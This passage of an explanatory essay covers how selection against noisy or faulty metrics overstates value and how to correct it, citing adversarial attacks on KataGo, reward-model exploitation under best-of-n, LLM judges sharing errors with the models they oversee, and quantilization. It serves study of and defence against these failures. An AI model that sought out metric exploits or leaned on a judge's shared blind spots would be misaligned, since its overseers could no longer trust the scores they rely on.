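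### When an agent adapts to each correction

Experiments with the board game Go show that corrections are less durable against an agent that responds to them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but other programs can beat it by luring it into misjudging groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo's developer added such positions to its training data.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the corrected version of KataGo never lost to the original attacker. After they trained the attacker against this version, it won 92% of its games. The training took 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. The developer then added more training positions, but another attacker still won 56% of its games, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

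The researchers also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of its games against it. The attacker did worse when the defender searched more deeply. It used another version of the ring, which human players can easily learn to handle. The defender's training on many examples of the fault had not generalised to this version.

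The corrections did have some effect. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an earlier study of KataGo, found that attackers needed more computation to reach the same win rate against a corrected program than against an uncorrected one. Much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical.

A buyer that starts checking machine parts for misleadingly shiny finishes faces the same problem if the supplier can look for another fault in the test. The outcome then depends on how much it costs the supplier to find the next exploit compared with what it costs the buyer to correct it. Labelling the highest-scoring parts may also miss the worst exploits, because a supplier that knows about the labelling can hold back the parts that use them until it is finished.

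## Telling the two effects apart and correcting each

After choosing a page, the firm can measure it twice more to find out how much of its overstatement is noise and how much comes from a metric fault. It shows the page to new visitors and records a fresh click rate. It also measures the goal, or something much closer to the goal than clicks. The overstatement then splits into two parts:

overstatement = (score at selection − fresh score) + (fresh score − measured value)

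Noise accounts for the drop from the score at selection to the fresh score, because only an error that changes on fresh data can disappear between the two. The remaining drop, from the fresh score to the measured value, comes from faults in the scoring.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one in five people who click on a typical page is still a customer a month later, so the firm divides clicks by five to predict customers. It tests each page on 10,000 visitors, shows the winner to 100,000 new visitors, and counts how many of them are customers after a month. The table gives the results per 10,000 visitors.

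| Measurement of the winning page | Clicks | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| At selection | 260 | 52 (predicted) |
| New visitors | 235 | 47 (predicted) |
| New visitors, one month later | | 31 (counted) |

The overstatement is 21 customers, of which 5 come from noise and 16 from the fault. Chance still typically shifts the fresh score by about one customer and the final count by about two. If the fresh score is one too high, the noise part will be one too low and the fault part one too high, but the total stays the same.

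Selection may not have caused all of the fault part. If the one-in-five rule is too optimistic, every page will fall short. The firm can check this by following up some randomly chosen pages in the same way. If they fall short by 2 customers on average, only 14 of the winner's 16 are due to selection.

The split is accurate only if the goal is measured accurately. Suppose the winning page signs people up for a plan that is hard to cancel, and 11 of the 31 customers remain only because they haven't managed to leave. The page is then worth 20 customers, and the true fault part is 27 instead of 16. Conversely, if the count misses customers who have moved to another account, the firm will see a fault where there is none.

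The split between the two effects also depends on what the chooser remeasures. Rescoring the chosen answer with the same fixed reward model gives the same score, so the estimated noise is always zero. Rescoring it with a second reward model trained on new comparisons would show how much of the error came from chance features of the first model's training data.

### How the gap changes with more options or a larger test

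A firm with records of several searches can look for supporting evidence in how the gap between score and value grows with the number of options. Normally distributed noise makes the gap grow slowly, so a sudden jump suggests that the search has reached a rare exploit.

This sign is unreliable in both directions. If goal, fault and noise are all normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the noise and fault parts are each 0.89 with ten options and 1.87 with a thousand, so their growth doesn't distinguish them. Noise can also jump, such as when a few customers place huge orders or a search keeps reusing one small test.

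The other sign is how the gap changes as the test grows. Measuring each option more times shrinks the part of the gap caused by noise, but not the part caused by a fault. A gap that persists therefore suggests a fault.

A gap that remains in a larger test can also come from noise that all the visitors share. If the test runs in a holiday week, adding visitors that week won't remove the holiday's effect, but running the test in another month would. The opposite mistake, taking a fault in the test for noise, is possible when a larger test covers new cases. Adding unit tests with new inputs can shrink the gap by exposing wrong programs, which reduces the fault rather than the noise.

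### Shrinkage

Bayesian shrinkage corrects for noise by using Bayes' rule to combine each score with what the chooser would expect before seeing it. The chooser then ranks options by expected true value, as in the earlier comparison of two pages with different numbers of visitors. Smith and Winkler recommend this as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. An unbiased estimate is right on average over repeated studies of one option, but a chooser needs to know the average true value of the options that received that estimate.

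A comment under the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example in which this changes the choice. Ten boxes contain gold coins, and each has a label estimating how many. One label reads 50 and is exact. Each of the other nine shows the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and those labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The box labelled 60 looks best.

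The variance of the nine labels is about 71.5, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so real differences between the boxes seem to account for only about 7% of the variation. The nine labels average 48.6. The box labelled 60 is therefore expected to hold about 49.4 coins, which is 48.6 plus 7% of the 11.4 difference. The box with exactly 50 is the better choice, and all nine uncertain boxes in fact held 45.

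Another commenter asks where the initial expectation should come from. The calculation above estimates it from the labels themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. Nine labels give only a rough estimate of how much the boxes differ, but a company with hundreds of past experiments can estimate this much more accurately.

Shrinkage doesn't correct faults in the metric. If the labels accurately counted counterfeit coins along with genuine ones, boxes with many counterfeits would have reliably high labels. The calculation would treat that variation as real and leave it in place.

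Both points apply to *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026), which describes eight rounds of improvements to the instructions for a mental-health chatbot called Ash. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed up to three new versions. The company tested these on users for about 48 hours and adopted the one with the largest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who return the following day. The measured gains added up to a relative improvement of 29.4%, but empirical-Bayes shrinkage reduced this to 13.2%, so more than half of the apparent gain was probably noise. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, though other changes to the app could have contributed.

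The corrected figure still measures retention, but the goal is better mental health. Zhu and colleagues chose retention over clinical questionnaires because the app records it automatically, and they cite evidence that Ash users who engage more also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. That association could weaken once the company selects instructions for retention, because people might come back to a chatbot that flatters them rather than helps them. Shrinkage doesn't correct for this problem, but the company partly addresses it by rejecting versions that do worse on separate checks for safety and flattery.

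A version of shrinkage can correct for a fault if the chooser has labels. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that someone who knows the exact relationship between metric and goal can calculate the expected goal value for any score. The firm could estimate that relationship from past pages whose customers it has counted. But few or no past pages will have scored close to a record-breaking score, so the estimate is weakest for the page the firm most wants to judge.

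### Fresh held-out data

Scoring the selected option again on held-out data removes the part of the overestimate that comes from noise, because the errors in that data didn't affect the selection. This method's main advantage over shrinkage is that it needs no assumptions about how true values vary. It doesn't correct for a fault in the measure itself, because a fresh measurement repeats the fault.

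Fresh data also does not improve a choice already made. It corrects the estimate but does not reduce the regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. Berman and colleagues show that the overstatement equals this regret plus the amount by which the winner's score exceeds the best option's true value.

Correcting an estimate can also make it less precise. Berman and colleagues warn that a company with a well-tested current version may correct the bias but then be too uncertain to tell whether switching is worthwhile. In their simulations, the uncorrected average was the best estimate when the options differed greatly, because luck rarely decided the winner.

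Held-out data is fresh only the first time it is used. If the firm measures its top five pages on the new visitors and publishes the one that does best, it has selected on those visitors too. Similarly, the acceptance rules in the self-improvement loops worked for single decisions on fresh items but not when the loop kept reusing the same items.

### A second metric

A second metric can correct for a fault in the first, because an option that scores well due to a fault in one metric may not score well on the other. This is why chemists rescore top molecules with a different program.

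How much this helps depends on how far the two metrics share their errors. Suppose k metrics have equally large errors, and every pair of them has an error correlation of r. Averaging the metrics multiplies the error variance by

r + (1 − r) ÷ k

Averaging nine metrics with independent errors reduces the error variance to a ninth, just as averaging nine repeat measurements does for noise. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of metrics leaves at least half the variance, because it removes only the part of the errors that the metrics don't share.

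The same limit applies when the second metric acts as a veto. Suppose each of two checks misses one exploit in 20. If the misses are independent, one exploit in 400 gets past both. If the second check misses 60% of the exploits that the first misses, about one in 33 gets past both, which is little better than using one check.

A second metric doesn't necessarily reduce noise either. If the firm calculates clicks and time spent reading from the same 10,000 visitors, an unusually eager group will raise both. To correct for both the noise and the fault, the firm has to measure the second metric on new visitors.

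### Shared errors between language models

Developers often use one language model to judge another's output, which works best if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes in two sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

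Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is probably partly because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and people might make those mistakes too. The cause makes little difference to someone who relies on a second model to catch the first one's errors.

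When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, this judge systematically overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same wrong answer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it sometimes marked their correct answers wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured the similarity between two models as their agreement beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Nine judge models marked other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this correlation reflects ability, since a good model tends to resemble a good judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after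 controlling for accuracy.

In one case, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so choosing by the judge's marks would have meant choosing the weaker model.

Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar errors. They acknowledge that their results are correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse. The models they studied are now old, and the trend may not have continued.

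Best-of-n selection makes errors that the generator and judge share more damaging. Suppose a judge has the right answer to 80% of questions and accepts only answers that match its own. On the other 20%, it accepts one particular wrong answer. If the generator writes that answer 30% of the time, ten draws will include it 97% of the time. If the generator makes different mistakes and writes it only 1% of the time, ten draws will include it about 10% of the time. The judge will then usually reject every draw, so the chooser can at least see that something is wrong.

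Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated, as those of language models tend to be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging the three models leaves 85% of the error variance, so they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 2.1. But the correlation probably overstates the models' shared faults, because an unlikely outcome makes every well-informed forecaster wrong in the same direction.

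Questions with definite answers avoid that problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time but made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one.

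### Stopping early or choosing at random among good options

Weaker selection limits the damage from rare exploits, even when the chooser can't recognise them. The simplest way to weaken selection is to generate fewer options. Khalaf and colleagues also study soft best-of-n, which chooses an option at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero, every option is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. A chooser can therefore reduce the selection pressure after generating the options by lowering λ.

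Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead picks at random from the top share q of a base distribution, such as the pages a language model ordinarily writes or the actions a person would be likely to take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that harm that the metric doesn't count can be, on average, at most 10 times as great when choosing from the top 10% as when choosing from the base itself, and at most 100 times as great when choosing from the top 1%.

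This is because no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base. If a share e of the options are exploits, the chance of choosing one is at most e/q. For best-of-n the limit is n × e, so a random pick from the top 1% has the same limit as best-of-100. The table compares the rules using the earlier example, in which one option in 10,000 is a worthless exploit and the metric is otherwise perfect.

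| Rule | Chance of choosing an exploit | Expected true value, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| Random pick from the top 1% | 1% | 2.64 |
| Best of 1,000 | 10% | 2.93 |
| Random pick from the top 0.1% | 10% | 3.06 |
| Random pick from the top 0.01% | 100% | 0.00 |

At equal risk, quantilization does slightly better, which fits Taylor's proof that it is the best strategy under this kind of limit. It also requires generating more options, because finding the top 1% reliably takes many more than 100. The last row shows that the chooser still needs some idea of how common exploits are.

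Quantilization doesn't help with noise. If goal and noise are both normal with equal variance, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options is worth 2.29 on average, while a random pick from the top ten is worth about 1.9. Half of the score is still error on average, so the chooser tends to get a less valuable option whose score overstates its value by the same proportion.

According to Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how far the metric can underrate an option, though it may overrate one by any amount. Without that limit, a few hugely underrated options in the base could offset equally large hidden losses, making the base look safe on average. Selecting from the top could then discard the underrated options and keep the losses. If overrating is limited but underrating is not, the best guarantee comes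 from either taking the highest-scoring option or copying the base.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, with mixed results. The quantilizers learned only from the recordings of human play that scored highest on a faulty metric, while plain imitators learned from all the recordings. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true goal than a program trained only to maximise the metric. They clearly beat imitation only in a game with a hopping robot, when they learned from the top 1% of recordings, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, which had only 380 recordings, so the top 1% was about four recordings.

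The method also depends on exploits being rare in the base. The discussion under *when to use quantilization*, a post on the same theory, gives the example of choosing a teacher at random from those whose students score above a threshold. This works if few teachers in the pool inflate their students' scores, but all of them might do so once they know the rule. Training a generator on the metric creates the same problem. If one page in ten is already an exploit, the top 1% may contain only exploits.

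### Pessimism about unfamiliar options

A chooser can lower the scores of options where the metric is least trustworthy, instead of weakening selection for every option. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and a reward model chose one. Accuracy rose to 79.3% as the number of answers grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512.

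Their remedy, which they call caution, penalizes unfamiliar answers. The reward model's inner layers turn each answer into a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a second network, without labels, to predict those numbers for typical answers that the language model had written to other GSM8K problems. The second network predicts well for answers like those and badly for unusual ones, so they use its prediction error to measure unfamiliarity. The chooser subtracts a penalty based on this error from the reward model's score and takes the answer with the highest result.

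The method reverses an older technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning program for situations it predicts badly so that it explores them.

With caution, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2% and 15.5%, which compare caution's peak with the reward model's peak and with its final accuracy. When both methods use 512 answers, caution's accuracy is 9.6 percentage points higher. The researchers also tested the method on harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), without retraining the second network. Each cell gives the highest accuracy, then the accuracy with 512 answers, in per cent.

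| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. Adding the penalty there reduced the harm from selecting by reward, but the reward model still didn't help. Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone came within about a point of the combined method, so it achieved most of the improvement at 512 answers by itself.

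Many of the answers that the penalty lowered in the ranking seem to have lacked the specially marked final answer that the instructions required. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without this mark first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another problem, a short, correct and properly marked answer rose from 976th to first. The researchers say that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number but some lack the required format. A simple check for the mark might therefore provide part of the same benefit.

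When the second network copied the reward model's design more closely, it predicted the reward model's internal values better but chose slightly worse answers, because it also predicted those values well for unusual answers. When the researchers had it predict the output of a random network instead, accuracy at 512 answers was at most 74.9%. Unfamiliarity seems useful mainly when it concerns features that the reward model relies on. The experiments used one small generator, and most used one reward model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current systems.

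Yu and colleagues also prove that pessimism helps in a simplified setting. They assume that an answer's true value depends only on familiar features, which the reward model scores correctly, and that all of the reward model's errors involve unfamiliar features. Pessimism's advantage over best-of-n then grows at least as fast as √(ln n). Under these assumptions, a good answer never needs to be unusual. In a search for new mathematical constructions, however, the best option may be unlike anything seen before, and a penalty on unfamiliarity could reject it along with the exploits.

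The penalty also misses faults that are common in ordinary answers. If many ordinary answers are too long and the reward model gives higher scores to longer ones, a long answer will not look unusual. The penalty doesn't correct for noise either, because a page that happened to get eager visitors looks no more unusual than the others. Pessimism can correct for noise if the penalty is larger for pages that fewer visitors saw. A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests taking extra measurements of the options that look best, then penalising the remaining uncertainty when making the final choice.

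### Closing faults as they are found

The most direct correction is to change the metric once someone has found an exploit. For the cache program, this meant rejecting programs that kept too many entries. Reward-model developers do it by adding labels on the latest search results. This correction works well when the metric has few faults and each has a reliable check.

Yu and colleagues argue that nobody can list every exploit in advance. Suppose ten faults each produce one exploit per 10,000 pages. Fixing one fault lowers the total rate from ten to nine per 10,000, and a search of 10,000 pages will still almost certainly find an exploit. The winner's overstatement may hardly change until the firm has fixed most of the faults.

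This correction can do harm when the error is noise. If a page that scored well by luck later disappoints, someone can usually find a feature to blame, such as its green button. A new rule against green buttons will exclude good pages without making the next winner's score any more accurate. Measuring the page on fresh visitors first avoids this, because there is no fault to look for if noise accounts for the whole gap.

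Against an opponent that learns from each correction, *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping the metric secret, for example by not telling employees which figures count in their evaluation. It predicts that this will fail against a superintelligent opponent. Secrecy is also hard to maintain with ordinary opponents. A supplier that never sees the buyer's test can still learn about it by submitting slightly different parts and seeing which ones the buyer accepts. The post also suggests using a metric so simple, and a search so strong, that an opponent has no room to add anything of its own to the winning option, but it says this is not a good plan.
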